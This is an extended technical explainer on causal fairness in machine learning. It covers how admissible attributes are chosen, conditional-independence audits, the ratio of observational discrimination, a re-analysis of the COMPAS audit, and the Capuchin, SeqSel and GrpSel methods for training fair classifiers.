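A simpler remedy is to replace zip code with what it is supposed to measure, such as the share of local jobs at a single employer or the announced closure of a plant. Race can still influence these through where people live, so somebody has to decide whether they are admissible. But it is easier to decide whether a lender may consider that an applicant's town is about to lose its main employer than whether it may consider zip code, and allowing the former does not let the lender use everything else that zip code reveals.

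In the United States, the legal risk of using an attribute can depend on the type of loan. The CFPB's new rule removes the effects test for credit in general, but the agency notes that the Fair Housing Act and state laws on disparate impact remain unchanged, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). A mortgage lender that uses zip code therefore still faces a legal risk that a car lender may not. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states that keep strict rules.

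The leading European case on the use of location is *CHEZ* (2015). A Bulgarian electricity company placed meters six to seven metres high in a mainly Roma district, too high for residents to read, and about 1.7 metres high elsewhere. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering. The European Court of Justice accepted this aim as legitimate but found that the practice would be disproportionate if it excessively burdened everyone in the district, including people who had never tampered with a meter. A lender who charges a whole neighbourhood more because some residents defaulted would face a similar objection.

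### A procedure for drawing up the list

The following steps do not guarantee a good list, but they make it possible for others to examine and challenge it.

1. List every recorded attribute, including those that the model will not use, and note which ones the sensitive attribute might influence.
2. Assign each one a role as sensitive, admissible, inadmissible or additional. Mark the doubtful cases as disputed, so that they do not become inadmissible by default.
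3. Give a reason for each admissible attribute. State why this decision needs it, whether it may record past discrimination, and whether a narrower attribute would serve as well. "It predicts the label" is not sufficient. For each additional attribute, give the evidence that it is unrelated to the sensitive one.
4. Repeat the analysis with the disputed attributes switched between admissible and inadmissible.
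5. Record who made each decision, when, on what legal basis, and whom they consulted.

Four disputed attributes give 16 possible lists, but Step 4 often requires checking an existing model against only two of them. Adding admissible attributes can only weaken the condition, so a model that passes when all four are inadmissible passes on every list, and one that fails when all four are admissible fails on every list. A model that fails the first check but passes the second needs further checks, and these show which attributes its fairness depends on.

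If the institution trains a new model for each list of admissible attributes, it can also compare the models' accuracy and the gaps between groups. Zheng and colleagues tested their own method in a similar way by moving useful attributes to the inadmissible class, one each for Adult and COMPAS and six for a larger census dataset. If a disputed attribute makes little difference to accuracy, the institution has little reason to insist on admitting it.

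The date in step 5 matters because the grounds for a list can change while the model stays the same. In June 2026, a US car lender could have cited the federal effects test to justify excluding zip code. By August that justification no longer applied, and the lender had to rely on state law, find a reason of its own, or reconsider the exclusion.

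## Checking whether data or a model meets the condition

Once an institution has chosen the admissible attributes, whether a model is justifiably fair is a factual question. An auditor who has a causal graph can answer it with the path criterion. If they have only data, they have to look for conditional independences, and this method can make an unfair system look fair or a fair one look unfair.

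### With a causal graph

You can check a model by adding the prediction to the graph, with an arrow from every attribute the model takes as an input, and then deleting all the admissible attributes and their arrows. If the remaining arrows don't lead from the sensitive attribute to the prediction, the model is justifiably fair. In the admissions example, deleting department leaves gender → hobbies → admission, so the process doesn't meet the criterion.

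The arrows into the prediction must show which attributes the model uses, not which ones past decision-makers used. A model trained on a committee's decisions may rely on gender even if the committee ignored it.

Whether a model passes depends on which arrows are missing from the graph. Suppose a lender's model uses wealth, which is admissible, and years at the current address, which is not. If the graph shows no influence of race on years at an address, the model passes, but adding an arrow from race to years at an address would make it fail. The lender should therefore list the missing arrows that the result depends on and give evidence for leaving each one out. The list is usually short, because it only needs the arrows that would let the sensitive attribute reach one of the model's inadmissible inputs without going through an admissible attribute.

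### With access to the model

An auditor who can run the model on invented records needs less causal knowledge. The auditor keeps a record's admissible inputs fixed, changes the others, and compares the predictions.

- If no such change ever alters a prediction, the model is justifiably fair whatever the causal graph looks like, because every experiment in the definition fixes the admissible inputs.
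- If changing only the sensitive attribute alters a prediction, the model is not justifiably fair, because one of the experiments fixes everything else.
- If changing only an inadmissible input, such as hobbies, alters a prediction, the auditor has to find out whether gender influences hobbies other than through an admissible attribute.

If the model has many inputs, the auditor can try only a sample of the possible changes to them. Testing a sample can show that the model uses an attribute, but it can't prove that the model doesn't.

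### The Markov boundary of the prediction

Often an auditor has only a table of people's attributes and the predictions they received. Salimi and colleagues prove that an algorithm is justifiably fair if the Markov boundary of its prediction lies within the admissible attributes, or MB(O) ⊆ **A**. This means that once the admissible attributes are known, nothing else in the table helps predict the output. Here is the proof for the case where the experiment fixes exactly the admissible attributes.

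1. Set **A** to **a** and S to s. The probability of a prediction o is then a weighted average,

   Pr(o | do(**A** = **a**), do(S = s)) = Σ Pr(o | **a**, s, **z**) w(**z**)

   where **z** stands for the values of the attributes with arrows into the fixed ones. The weights w(**z**) add up to 1 but may depend on s.
2. Because the Markov boundary lies within **A**, knowing s and **z** adds nothing once **a** is known. Each Pr(o | **a**, s, **z**) therefore equals Pr(o | **a**).
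3. This number is the same in every term, so it comes out of the sum, and the weights add up to 1. The result is Pr(o | **a**) for both values of S.

The same steps work for every larger set **K**, and none of them uses faithfulness.

To find the boundary, Salimi and colleagues use an existing method called the Grow-Shrink algorithm. It starts with an empty set, adds attributes that still help to predict the output, and then removes any that have become redundant. An auditor who only wants to know whether the boundary lies within **A** can instead test one statement directly:

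O ⫫ S, **I** | **A**

The test must not condition on inadmissible attributes. In the Adult data, 30% of men and 11% of women have a high income. Salimi and colleagues describe a tool, HypDB, that looks for the attributes behind such a gap and adjusts for them. After it adjusts for marital status, education and other attributes, the figures are 11% and 10%. Marital status accounts for the largest part of the original gap and is usually classed as inadmissible, so adjusting for it hides influence that an auditor should detect, and the small remaining gap doesn't show that gender hardly matters.

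### From the label to the prediction

Before anyone trains a model, there are no predictions to test, only labels. Salimi and colleagues show that the label can take the prediction's place under certain conditions. The test on the training data is

Y ⫫ S, **I** | **A**

(The version printed in *Capuchin* leaves out S, although the experiments include it. S has to be there if the model can use it.)

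The step from Y to O requires a *reasonable classifier*, meaning that Pr(O = 1 | **x**) is approximately equal to Pr(Y = 1 | **x**) for every combination of inputs **x**. If the data pass the test and the inputs include all the admissible attributes, then Pr(Y = 1 | **x**) depends only on the admissible part of **x**, and so, approximately, does Pr(O = 1 | **x**). Once the inputs are known, attributes that the model does not receive add no information about its output. The Markov boundary of O therefore lies within **A**, and the previous result applies.

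The argument fails if the model lacks an admissible attribute that the label depends on. Suppose a college admits 60% of applicants to department A and 20% of applicants to department B, and considers nothing else. Regardless of sex, 80% of chess players and 20% of other applicants apply to A. The data pass the test because hobby and gender are irrelevant to admission once department is known. But a model trained on hobby alone uses it as a stand-in for department, learning an admission rate of 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52% for chess players and 28% for others. If 70% of men and 30% of women play chess, the model will admit about 45% of men and 35% of women, even if everyone has to apply to the same department.

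Salimi and colleagues cover this case with a second version of the condition, which uses only the attributes the model will receive. It requires the label to be independent of the inadmissible inputs given the admissible inputs. The chess data fail this version because hobby is the only input and it predicts admission. This version is also more flexible because it lets a developer leave out an admissible attribute that adds nothing to the others.

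Some ordinary classifiers are not reasonable in the required sense. Suppose that, among people with the same admissible attributes, 51% of men and 49% of women repaid their loans. If a model can use gender and approves everyone whose chance of repayment is above one half, it will approve all of these men and none of these women. A two-point difference in repayment, which a test could easily miss, becomes a 100-point difference in approvals. A model that is too simple can also cause problems. If income levels off as working hours increase, but the model can fit only a straight line, it may give weight to marital status just because that improves the fit.

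In an appendix to *CausalPre*, Zheng and colleagues state a theorem about classifiers and a separate corollary about the data used to train them. Elsewhere they use the label and the prediction interchangeably, which is convenient in proofs. But a claim about a finished model requires checking the model's own predictions, even if its training data passed the check.

### Is a causal model unnecessary?

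Nobody has to draw a causal graph to guarantee justifiable fairness, but the proof assumes that one exists. The appendix of *Capuchin* also assumes that all the relevant attributes are recorded, including any common causes, and that every combination of values can occur. These assumptions qualify Salimi and colleagues' statement that their definition "can be guaranteed even in the absence of causal models". The *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* repeats that statement and says that one only needs to be able to tell admissible attributes from inadmissible ones. A later chapter of the survey explains that unrecorded common causes can make it impossible to calculate the effect of an intervention from data.

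An unrecorded common cause can make an unfair process pass the check. In the earlier example based on Kruskal's objection, a department discriminates against women who are state residents. It still admits 40% of each sex, because all of its female applicants are residents and only half of its male applicants are. If the data do not include residence and the other departments also have equal rates, admission is independent of gender given department. But suppose the college assigned everyone to this department and admitted non-resident women at the same 20% rate as non-resident men. Only half of the women would then be residents, and the department would admit 40% of men and 30% of women.

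Missing combinations of values can have the same effect. Suppose every chess player applies to department A, everyone else applies to department B, and the college admits only chess players. Department then predicts the decision perfectly, so hobby and gender add no information, and the data pass. If everyone had to apply to department A, the college would admit 70% of men and 30% of women, because those are the shares who play chess. Nobody can detect this disparity from the data because no chess player in them applied to department B.

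The importance of these assumptions depends on what the auditor is checking. If the data record all of a model's inputs and contain every combination of them, a pass means that the output varies only with the admissible inputs. Unrecorded common causes then make no difference, because the model's output depends only on its inputs. For human decisions, or a system with secret inputs, the auditor has to defend the causal claim that no important common cause is missing from the data.

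### When a fair system fails

The independence conditions are sufficient for justifiable fairness but not necessary, so a system can fail the test and still be justifiably fair. College II, for example, which selects purely by qualifications, is justifiably fair. But it will fail a test of whether admission is independent of gender given department, because department is a collider.

Recording qualifications does not help as long as they count as inadmissible. The Markov boundary of the decision is then qualifications alone, which lies outside the admissible set. The solution, provided that gender really doesn't influence them, is to classify them as an additional attribute **W** and test

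O ⫫ S, **I** | **A**, **W**

College II passes this test, since gender and department are irrelevant once qualifications are known.

Although the failed test is a false alarm about College II's own behaviour, it is a useful warning to anyone who wants to train a model on the college's records. If the records contain gender and department but not qualifications, a reasonable classifier that receives both attributes will learn to give men who apply to department A a 100% chance of admission and women an 80% chance. This model uses gender directly, so it is not justifiably fair, even though the college was.

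Salimi and colleagues point out that selecting a subset of the records can cause the same problem, introducing bias even if the full dataset has none. For example, a lender knows who repaid only among the applicants it approved. If both gender and financial prudence affected approval, they may be correlated among borrowers even if they are unrelated among applicants. An auditor should therefore ask how people got into the dataset before interpreting any dependence in it.

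### What a statistical test can establish

The examples so far have used exact rates, but an auditor with real data has to estimate them from a limited number of people, and conditioning on the admissible attributes divides those people into small groups. Four admissible attributes with ten values each produce 10,000 combinations. The version of the Adult data used by Zheng and colleagues has 32,561 records, which would average about three people per combination.

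A standard test assumes independence and rejects it only if the data would be surprising under that assumption, so passing the test does not show that independence holds. Suppose a model approves 50% of men and 40% of women with the same admissible attributes. In a sample of 50 men and 50 women, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate will detect this difference only about one time in six. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the auditor needs nearly 400 people of each sex. Testing many groups separately also produces false alarms, since a perfectly fair model will fail about five of every 100 tests at that 5% rate.

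In their experiments, Salimi and colleagues found that the discrimination remaining after they applied their method was mostly not statistically significant, and they take this as a sign that the method is robust. The result is equally consistent with test sets that were too small to detect the remaining discrimination. To support a claim of fairness, an auditor should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and then show that the confidence interval excludes differences of that size.

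The difficulty is more fundamental if an admissible attribute is continuous, like exact income. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that, in this case, a test that raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time whenever conditional independence holds will also detect any real dependence at most 5% of the time, whatever the sample size. An auditor could do as well by ignoring the data and raising the alarm at random 5% of the time.

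No two people have exactly the same income, so comparing like with like requires assuming that people with similar incomes get similar treatment. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two quantities that both depend on the thirtieth decimal place of a third. The two are independent once the third is known, but they seem strongly related, and the third seems irrelevant, to anyone who doesn't know to look at that decimal place. For any given test and any real dependence, there is a case of this kind that the test cannot distinguish from the real dependence.

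Shah and Peters's result does not apply if the admissible attributes take only a few values, because the auditor can then run an ordinary independence test among people who share the same values and combine the results. Dividing income into bands makes this possible, but the test then compares people whose incomes are similar rather than equal. Suppose a lender approves everyone who earns more than $30,000, and the auditor uses a band from $20,000 to $40,000. If the men in this band earn more than the women, the lender will approve more of the men, and the auditor will find a gender gap even though approval depends only on income. Wide bands can also hide a real gap. When Salimi and colleagues used a coarsely banded version of the COMPAS data, the racial difference in the labels was no longer significant.

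Shah and Peters propose the *generalised covariance measure*, a test that avoids bands. The auditor predicts both the sensitive attribute and the decision from the admissible attributes, and checks whether the errors of the two predictions are correlated. If they are, the sensitive attribute and the decision are related in a way that the admissible attributes don't explain. The test is valid for large samples as long as both predictions are accurate enough. Studying a closely related family of tests, He and colleagues find that false alarms come mainly from errors in the prediction step.

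The measure can also miss discrimination because it averages over all values of the admissible attributes. At College I, which favours men in department A and women in department B, the covariance between being a man and being admitted is +0.096 in A and −0.096 in B. Half of the applicants apply to each department, so the average is zero and the test misses the discrimination. Versions that give different weights to different departments can detect it, but He and colleagues found that tuning their tests to detect more real dependence could also make false alarms more frequent.

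### The ratio of observational discrimination

A yes-or-no test doesn't show how large a violation is. With a causal graph, an analyst could calculate the two sides of the K-fairness equation for each required set **K** and compare them. For cases without a graph, Salimi and colleagues propose the *ratio of observational discrimination* (ROD), which compares the odds of a favourable prediction between two groups with the same relevant admissible attributes. The odds are the probability of a favourable prediction divided by the probability of an unfavourable one. If S = 1 is the protected group,

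ROD(**a**) = [Pr(O = 1 | S = 0, **a**) / Pr(O = 0 | S = 0, **a**)] ÷ [Pr(O = 1 | S = 1, **a**) / Pr(O = 0 | S = 1, **a**)]

A value of 1 means the data show no difference at **a**. A value above 1 suggests discrimination against the protected group, and a value below 1 suggests discrimination in its favour. When the groups differ, the odds ratio is further from 1 than the ratio of probabilities. In department A of College I, a man is four times as likely to be admitted as a woman (80% against 20%), but his odds are 4 and hers are 1/4, so the ROD is 16. In department B, the ROD is 1/16.

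To get a single figure, one can take the arithmetic mean of the ratios or use a pooled odds ratio. A common choice for pooling is the *Mantel-Haenszel* method. For each department, multiply the number of men admitted by the number of women rejected and divide by the number of applicants. Then do the same with men rejected and women admitted. The pooled ratio is the sum of the first results divided by the sum of the second. For College I, this is

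(16 × 64/100 + 16 × 4/100) / (4 × 16/100 + 64 × 16/100) = 10.88 / 10.88 = 1

| | Department A | Department B | Arithmetic mean | Pooled ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College I (unfair) | 16 | 1/16 | 8.03 | 1 |
| College II (fair) | Infinite | 3.2 | Infinite | 3.67 |

The pooled ratio hides the discrimination at College I, where the two departments' effects cancel out, and wrongly suggests discrimination at College II, where department is a collider. The arithmetic mean shows that something is wrong at College I but doesn't identify the problem. Swapping men and women in the calculation also gives 8.03, so it would seem to show discrimination against either sex. An auditor should therefore report the ROD for each group, along with the group's size and a confidence interval, and treat any single figure as a supplement.

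### Why published ROD figures are not comparable

The 2019 definition holds equal only the admissible attributes in the Markov boundary of the prediction. In College II, if the data include qualifications and these count as inadmissible, the Markov boundary contains no admissible attribute. The definition then compares the overall admission rates, which are 50% for both sexes, so the ROD is 1. Conditioning on department would bring back the false alarm. Leaving out irrelevant attributes also keeps the groups larger.

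This precaution does not always work. Suppose department B has room for only 80% of its qualified applicants and chooses among them by lottery. Department now affects the decision, so it belongs to the Markov boundary. Gender still influences admission only through department, so the college remains justifiably fair. But department B now admits 32 of 90 men and 8 of 50 women, which gives an ROD of 2.9. Salimi and colleagues state that, under faithfulness, an ROD of 1 is equivalent to justifiable fairness, but in this example a justifiably fair process has a different ROD. Also holding qualifications equal would solve the problem here.

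In *CausalPre*, Zheng and colleagues use the same name for a different calculation. They take the odds ratio for every combination of values of all the admissible attributes, compute the unweighted mean, and choose the pair of sensitive groups with the largest mean. They then report the absolute value of that mean's logarithm, rescaled to between 0 and 1, where 0 means no discrimination. Because the mean is unweighted, a combination shared by three people counts as much as one shared by three thousand. The mean also exaggerates random variation, since ratios of 2 and 1/2, which balance each other, have a mean of 1.25 rather than 1.

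For College II with qualifications recorded, the 2019 method gives a ratio of 1, which indicates no discrimination, while the 2025 method includes the infinite ratio in department A. Even without colliders, the choice of attributes changes the result. Suppose two categories each contain half of the men and half of the women. A model approves 80% of men and 50% of women in the first category, and 50% of men and 20% of women in the second. The odds ratio is 4 in both categories. If the auditor ignores the categories, the approval rates are 65% for men and 35% for women, and the odds ratio falls to 3.4, even though the categories are independent of gender.

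The scales differ too. *Capuchin* rescales the ROD so that no discrimination is 0 in one set of results and 1 in another. Comparisons between methods should use only figures from the same experiment in the same paper, or figures recalculated from the predictions.

### The COMPAS audit

The dataset is named after COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016, ProPublica journalists collected data on more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County and followed their later arrests. Among people who did not reoffend, 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had been scored as high-risk. Northpointe replied that people with high scores were equally likely to reoffend whatever their race. Both were right. If groups reoffend at different rates, a tool generally cannot equalise both the share of non-reoffenders scored as high-risk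 and the share of high scorers who reoffend.

Salimi and colleagues instead compared the scores of people with similar records. They calculated the ROD for actual reoffending and for a high COMPAS score. Both outcomes are unfavourable, so here a ratio below 1 means that Black defendants have the higher odds. The 95% confidence interval was 0.7 to 0.9 for reoffending and 0.3 to 0.5 for a high score, so among people with similar records, Black defendants had about 1.1 to 1.4 times the odds of reoffending but 2 to 3.3 times the odds of a high score. Salimi and colleagues conclude that COMPAS overestimated the odds of reoffending by a factor of nearly 2 and that the scores are "highly racially biased".

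The audit shows that prior convictions and charge severity leave a large racial gap in the scores unexplained, and establishing this doesn't require knowing how COMPAS works. The claim that COMPAS overestimates risk is weaker, because an accurate tool could produce the same figures. Suppose that, among defendants with the same record, 60% of Black and 40% of white defendants have a risk factor missing from the data, such as unstable housing, and that 60% of people with this factor reoffend, compared with 30% of people without it, regardless of race. A tool that gives a high score to exactly those with the factor would be accurate, yet it would give high scores to 60% of these Black defendants and 40% of these white defendants.

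| | Black defendants | White defendants | ROD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 48% | 42% | 0.78 |
| Receive a high score | 60% | 40% | 0.44 |

Both ratios fall within the intervals that Salimi and colleagues found, yet 60% of the people with high scores reoffend in each group. The ratio for the score is more extreme because the tool turns a moderate difference in risk into a choice between "high" and "low". This does not make the tool justifiably fair, because it violates the definition if housing is inadmissible and race influences housing other than through an admissible attribute. We cannot tell from the two intervals whether the tool violates the definition.

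Other uncertainties could make COMPAS look better or worse. Salimi and colleagues list age as admissible, but their conclusion mentions only prior convictions and charges. If they did not hold age equal, an age difference between the groups could explain part of the gap. The data also record arrests, not offences. If the police detect a larger share of the offences that Black defendants commit, the true ratio for reoffending is closer to 1 than the interval suggests, and the scores are harder to justify.

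The audit is a good reason to demand the tool's inputs from its maker. An auditor who had them could vary the inadmissible inputs while holding the admissible ones fixed, and see which inadmissible inputs affect the score.

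## Training a classifier that meets the condition

The simplest way to make a classifier justifiably fair is to train it on the admissible attributes alone. A second method also uses other attributes that pass statistical tests. A third keeps every attribute but changes the training data so that the inadmissible ones no longer help predict the label.

### Training on the admissible attributes alone

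A classifier that uses only admissible inputs is always justifiably fair, so the developer doesn't need a causal graph, an independence test or a classifier that fits the data well. But the developer must leave out inadmissible attributes and anything computed from them, such as a credit score that another system derived partly from marital status.

Meeting the condition can make a classifier less accurate. At College II, which admits exactly the qualified applicants, a model that uses only the department is most accurate when it admits everyone who applies to department A and rejects everyone who applies to B. This matches the college's decisions for 50 + 90 = 140 of the 200 applicants, or 70%. A model that also used qualifications could match all of them. Salimi and colleagues warn that dropping even one inadmissible attribute can reduce accuracy.

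Dropping an inadmissible attribute also doesn't stop an admissible one from acting as a proxy for it. In the earlier chess example, the computer science department admits 52% of its applicants, but would admit only 40% if everyone had to apply. A model trained on department alone learns the 52% rate, which the chess players' success has raised, and applies it to every computer science applicant. The definition allows this because the influence passes through department.

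This method doesn't help someone who publishes a dataset, because the publisher may have to include every column and can't control which ones people will train on.

### Adding attributes that pass independence tests

Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness*, look for attributes that a classifier can use without becoming unfair. Their algorithm SeqSel starts with the admissible attributes **A** and tests each remaining attribute X, apart from the sensitive ones, in two phases:

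1. Keep X if it is independent of the sensitive attribute given some subset of **A**, which may be the empty set. Call the attributes kept in this phase **C**₁.
2. Among the rest, keep X if it is independent of the label given **A** and **C**₁.

The classifier then trains on **A** and every feature kept in either phase. At College II, qualifications depend on gender within a department but not overall, so they pass the first phase with the empty subset of **A** and the model can use them. In the admissions example with hobbies, gender affects hobbies and hobbies affect admission even within a department, so hobbies fail both phases.

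Galhotra and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier is fair when an experiment fixes exactly the admissible attributes, a weaker condition that some papers call interventional fairness. The attributes from the first phase also satisfy the full definition. Under faithfulness, X can be independent of S given admissible attributes only if every directed path from S to X passes through an admissible attribute, so the path criterion holds.

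The second phase is harder to justify. Its attributes add nothing to an optimal classifier, and the proof assumes that the classifier ignores them. But Galhotra and colleagues found that several of these attributes affected the predictions of the classifiers they trained. The guarantee doesn't apply when this happens, so a cautious developer should skip this phase.

Both phases also miss some safe attributes. Suppose gender affects which department people apply to, each department sets its own aptitude test, and talent affects both the choice of department and the test score. The score depends on gender both overall and within a department, because conditioning on department links gender with talent. The score therefore fails the first phase, although gender influences it only through department. Galhotra and colleagues show that finding such attributes requires an experiment or knowledge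 of the graph.

Keeping an unsafe attribute is a more serious error. Four admissible attributes have 16 subsets, and an attribute is kept if it passes the test with any one of them. A proxy is therefore kept if just one of the 16 tests is too weak to detect its link with the sensitive attribute. Attributes that pass individually can also reveal the sensitive attribute in combination. Suppose one column holds a random digit, 0 or 1, and another records whether that digit matches the code for the applicant's sex. Each column alone is independent of sex, but together they reveal it. The faithfulness assumption rules out such cases in theory, but a developer should still test the selected attributes jointly.

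SeqSel needs many tests when there are many attributes, and each test can raise a false alarm. GrpSel, a faster version, tests all the candidates at once. If the group passes, it keeps them all. If not, it splits the group in two at random and repeats the test on each half. This saves the most work when few attributes are unsafe. On Adult it needed 23 tests instead of 125, and on the German Credit data, a set of 1,000 loan applicants, 81 instead of 525. In simulated data with 1,000 records and 1,000 attributes, SeqSel wrongly rejected about 47 harmless attributes and GrpSel fewer than five. (GrpSel doesn't solve the problem of the two columns that reveal sex together. The pair fails, but then each half passes.)

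Galhotra and colleagues measured the mutual information between the sensitive attribute and the outcome given the admissible attributes, which is zero under conditional independence. The medical data in the table come from a US survey of health spending. Race is the sensitive attribute, and arthritis is the only admissible one.

| Dataset | In the original labels | In GrpSel's predictions |
|---|---|---|
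| Medical expenditure | 0.015 | 0.0 |
| German Credit | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| COMPAS | 0.01 | 0.0 |
| Adult | 0.03 | 0.01 |

A third of the dependence therefore remained on the Adult dataset. Classifiers trained on all attributes were the most accurate, and those trained only on the admissible ones did quite poorly. SeqSel and GrpSel lost little accuracy and were fairer than Capuchin, the repair system described below.

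That last ranking partly reflects how they measured fairness. Besides conditional dependence, they compared error rates between groups. A justifiably fair rule can produce large differences between groups through an admissible attribute, so they were wrong to justify this comparison by saying that causal fairness implies equal treatment of groups. They ran into this problem on COMPAS, where the admissible attributes correlate with race.

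### Repairing the training data

Salimi and colleagues' system, Capuchin, keeps the attributes and adds or removes rows of the training data until the label is independent of the sensitive and inadmissible attributes given the admissible ones. A reasonable classifier trained on the result is then justifiably fair. In their shorter article, they explain this as a substitute for changing the causes themselves, since a developer can't remove a causal influence from society but can make the data look as if that influence were absent.

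They translate the independence condition into a constraint that database researchers already know how to enforce, in order to find a repair that changes as few rows as possible. Let Y be the label, X the sensitive and inadmissible attributes combined, and Z the admissible ones. The *multivalued dependency* Z ↠ X holds if, for each value of Z, the rows form a complete grid, with every X value found in those rows appearing with every Y value found in them.

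A database table in this theory has no duplicate rows, but the number of duplicates matters for learning. Capuchin handles this in four steps:

1. Number the copies of each distinct row 1, 2, 3 and so on in a new column K.
2. Require Z ↠ KX, so that every numbered value of X in a group appears with every label in that group.
3. Insert or delete rows until the dependency holds, changing as few as possible.
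4. Remove the column K and count the rows again.

Salimi and colleagues illustrate this with eight rows. Seven have Z = c: three with X = a and Y = a, two with X = a and Y = b, and two with X = b and Y = a. The eighth has X = b, Y = b and Z = d, and needs no repair because it is alone in its group. Among the seven, Y = a in 60% of the rows with X = a and 100% of the rows with X = b. The repair shown in the paper removes one row with X = a and Y = a, removes one with X = b and Y = a, and inserts one with X = b and Y = b. This leaves two rows with each label for X = a and one with each label for X = b, so half the rows for each value of X now have Y = a.

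### Three solvers

Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time on large datasets. Capuchin includes three methods for finding a good repair.

The first is weighted *MaxSAT*, the problem of choosing true or false for many variables so that the satisfied conditions have the greatest total weight. Each row that could appear in the repaired table gets one variable, which is true if the row is included. Hard conditions enforce the grid by requiring that a table containing (x₁, y₁, z) and (x₂, y₂, z) also contain (x₁, y₂, z). The soft conditions are that each original row stays and each absent row stays absent. The solver must satisfy all the hard conditions and break as few soft ones as possible.

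The number of hard conditions grows quickly with the size of a group. The seven rows with Z = c produce five numbered values of X and two labels, which need 5 × 4 × 2 × 1 = 40 conditions. A group with 100 numbered values and two labels needs 19,800. MaxSAT therefore suits sparse data, where the admissible attributes divide people into many small groups. A partial version gives the solver only a small fraction of the hard conditions, so some of the dependence remains.

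The second solver uses *matrix factorisation*. It represents each group's counts as a matrix with one row for each value of X and one column for each label. X and Y are independent in the group exactly when this matrix has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same row. The solver looks for the nearest rank-one matrix with no negative entries. In the example, the matrix has rows (3, 2) and (2, 0), and its nearest rank-one matrix has rows (3.2, 1.6) and (1.6, 0.8).

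The third, *independent coupling*, needs no search. It replaces each count with its row total times its column total, divided by the size of the group. Five of the seven rows have X = a and five have Y = a, so the first count becomes 5 × 5 / 7, or about 3.6. The others become 1.4, 1.4 and 0.6.

| Counts for Z = c | X = a, Y = a | X = a, Y = b | X = b, Y = a | X = b, Y = b | Overall share with Y = a |
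|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 71% |
| Repair printed in the paper | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Delete the rows with Y = b | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| Delete the rows with X = b | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Matrix factorisation | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 67% |
| Independent coupling | 3.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 71% |

The printed repair changes three rows, but deleting two is enough, in either of the ways shown in the table. Both smaller repairs are worse for training. One leaves a single label in the group, so there is nothing to learn, and the other removes everyone with X = b. The number of changed rows is therefore a poor measure of the damage a repair does. A solver that minimises it may delete every row of a minority group because it has few rows.

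The numbering in step 1 causes another distortion, which the paper doesn't discuss. A complete grid contains each numbered value of X once with every label, so all the labels left in a group must be equally common. This is why the printed repair lowers the share of label a from 71% to 50%. Similarly, if 90% of the borrowers in a group repaid, an exact repair that kept both labels would lower that share to 50%. Capuchin would even change a group with counts of 4, 2, 2 and 1, where X and the label are already independent, because the numbered table would violate the dependency. Attaching the number to the label instead would make all the values of X equally common in each group.

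Independent coupling keeps the original share of each label and each value of X. Its counts are fractions, so the developer should give them to the learning algorithm as weights. Rounding them to whole rows would produce 4, 1, 1 and 1, and label a would then make up 80% of the rows with X = a but only 50% of those with X = b.

### What repair can gain over dropping attributes

Write Pr′ for the distribution after independent coupling. In terms of the original distribution,

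Pr′(y, s, **i**, **a**) = Pr(y, **a**) Pr(s, **i**, **a**) / Pr(**a**)

Dividing both sides by Pr(s, **i**, **a**), which coupling leaves unchanged, gives

Pr′(y | s, **i**, **a**) = Pr(y | **a**)

The right side is what a classifier learns from the original data if its only inputs are the admissible attributes. A perfect learner would therefore make the same predictions whether the developer coupled the data or dropped the other columns. An exact repair with either of the other solvers also leaves only the admissible attributes useful for predicting the label, but it may change how the label depends on them. That change cannot make a perfect learner more accurate on the original population.

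If a repaired dataset produces a more accurate classifier than dropping attributes does, the repair must have been incomplete or the classifier must have learned imperfectly. Salimi and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy in their experiments to enforcing independence only approximately. The extra accuracy therefore comes with some remaining influence from the inadmissible attributes. Repair still offers a dataset that others can use with all its columns, and a way to choose how much of the discrimination to remove.

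### The 2019 experiments

Salimi and colleagues tested Capuchin on the Adult dataset (about 48,000 records) and the COMPAS dataset (about 7,000). They trained a linear model, a random forest and a neural network, and used five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. In each fold, they repaired only the training data. Repairs took between 2 and 40 seconds.

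For every classifier, all the solvers brought the ratio of observational discrimination (ROD) closer to 1, its value when the data show no discrimination. The paper's most attractive result was on Adult, where the partial MaxSAT repair removed almost half of the measured bias and lowered accuracy by one percentage point. The classifier was still not justifiably fair, because more than half of the bias remained. The original bias had favoured men, but the bias remaining after the repairs generally favoured women. MaxSAT did best on Adult, where four or more admissible attributes create many small groups, while the other two solvers did better on COMPAS, which has larger groups. Some classifiers trained on repaired COMPAS data were more accurate than those trained on the original data, which Salimi and colleagues attribute to less overfitting.

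They also compared Capuchin with two earlier methods for changing data. Feldman and colleagues' method adjusts each attribute until its distribution is the same in both groups. Calmon and colleagues' method randomly changes the attributes and the label to weaken the link between the label and the sensitive attribute, while limiting how much any person's record can change. For example, it can forbid changing a record from no prior convictions to ten.

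For this comparison, Salimi and colleagues simplified the data to a few attributes with values grouped into broad bands, and treated all the attributes as admissible. On Adult, every method brought the ROD much closer to 1, and Capuchin lost less accuracy than the two earlier methods. On COMPAS, the earlier methods made the average predictions for the two races more equal but moved the ROD further from 1, though not always significantly. Most of Capuchin's solvers were again more accurate, but MaxSAT was less accurate than Feldman's method.

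Equalising the averages can move the ROD away from 1. In the admissions example, Rule 1 from the earlier comparison of definitions admits 60% of applicants to department A and 20% of applicants to department B, so it admits 48% of men and 32% of women overall. To admit 40% of each group, a college could lower men's chances by 8 percentage points in each department and raise women's by the same amount. Department A would then admit 52% of men and 68% of women, and its ROD would fall from 1 to about 0.5.

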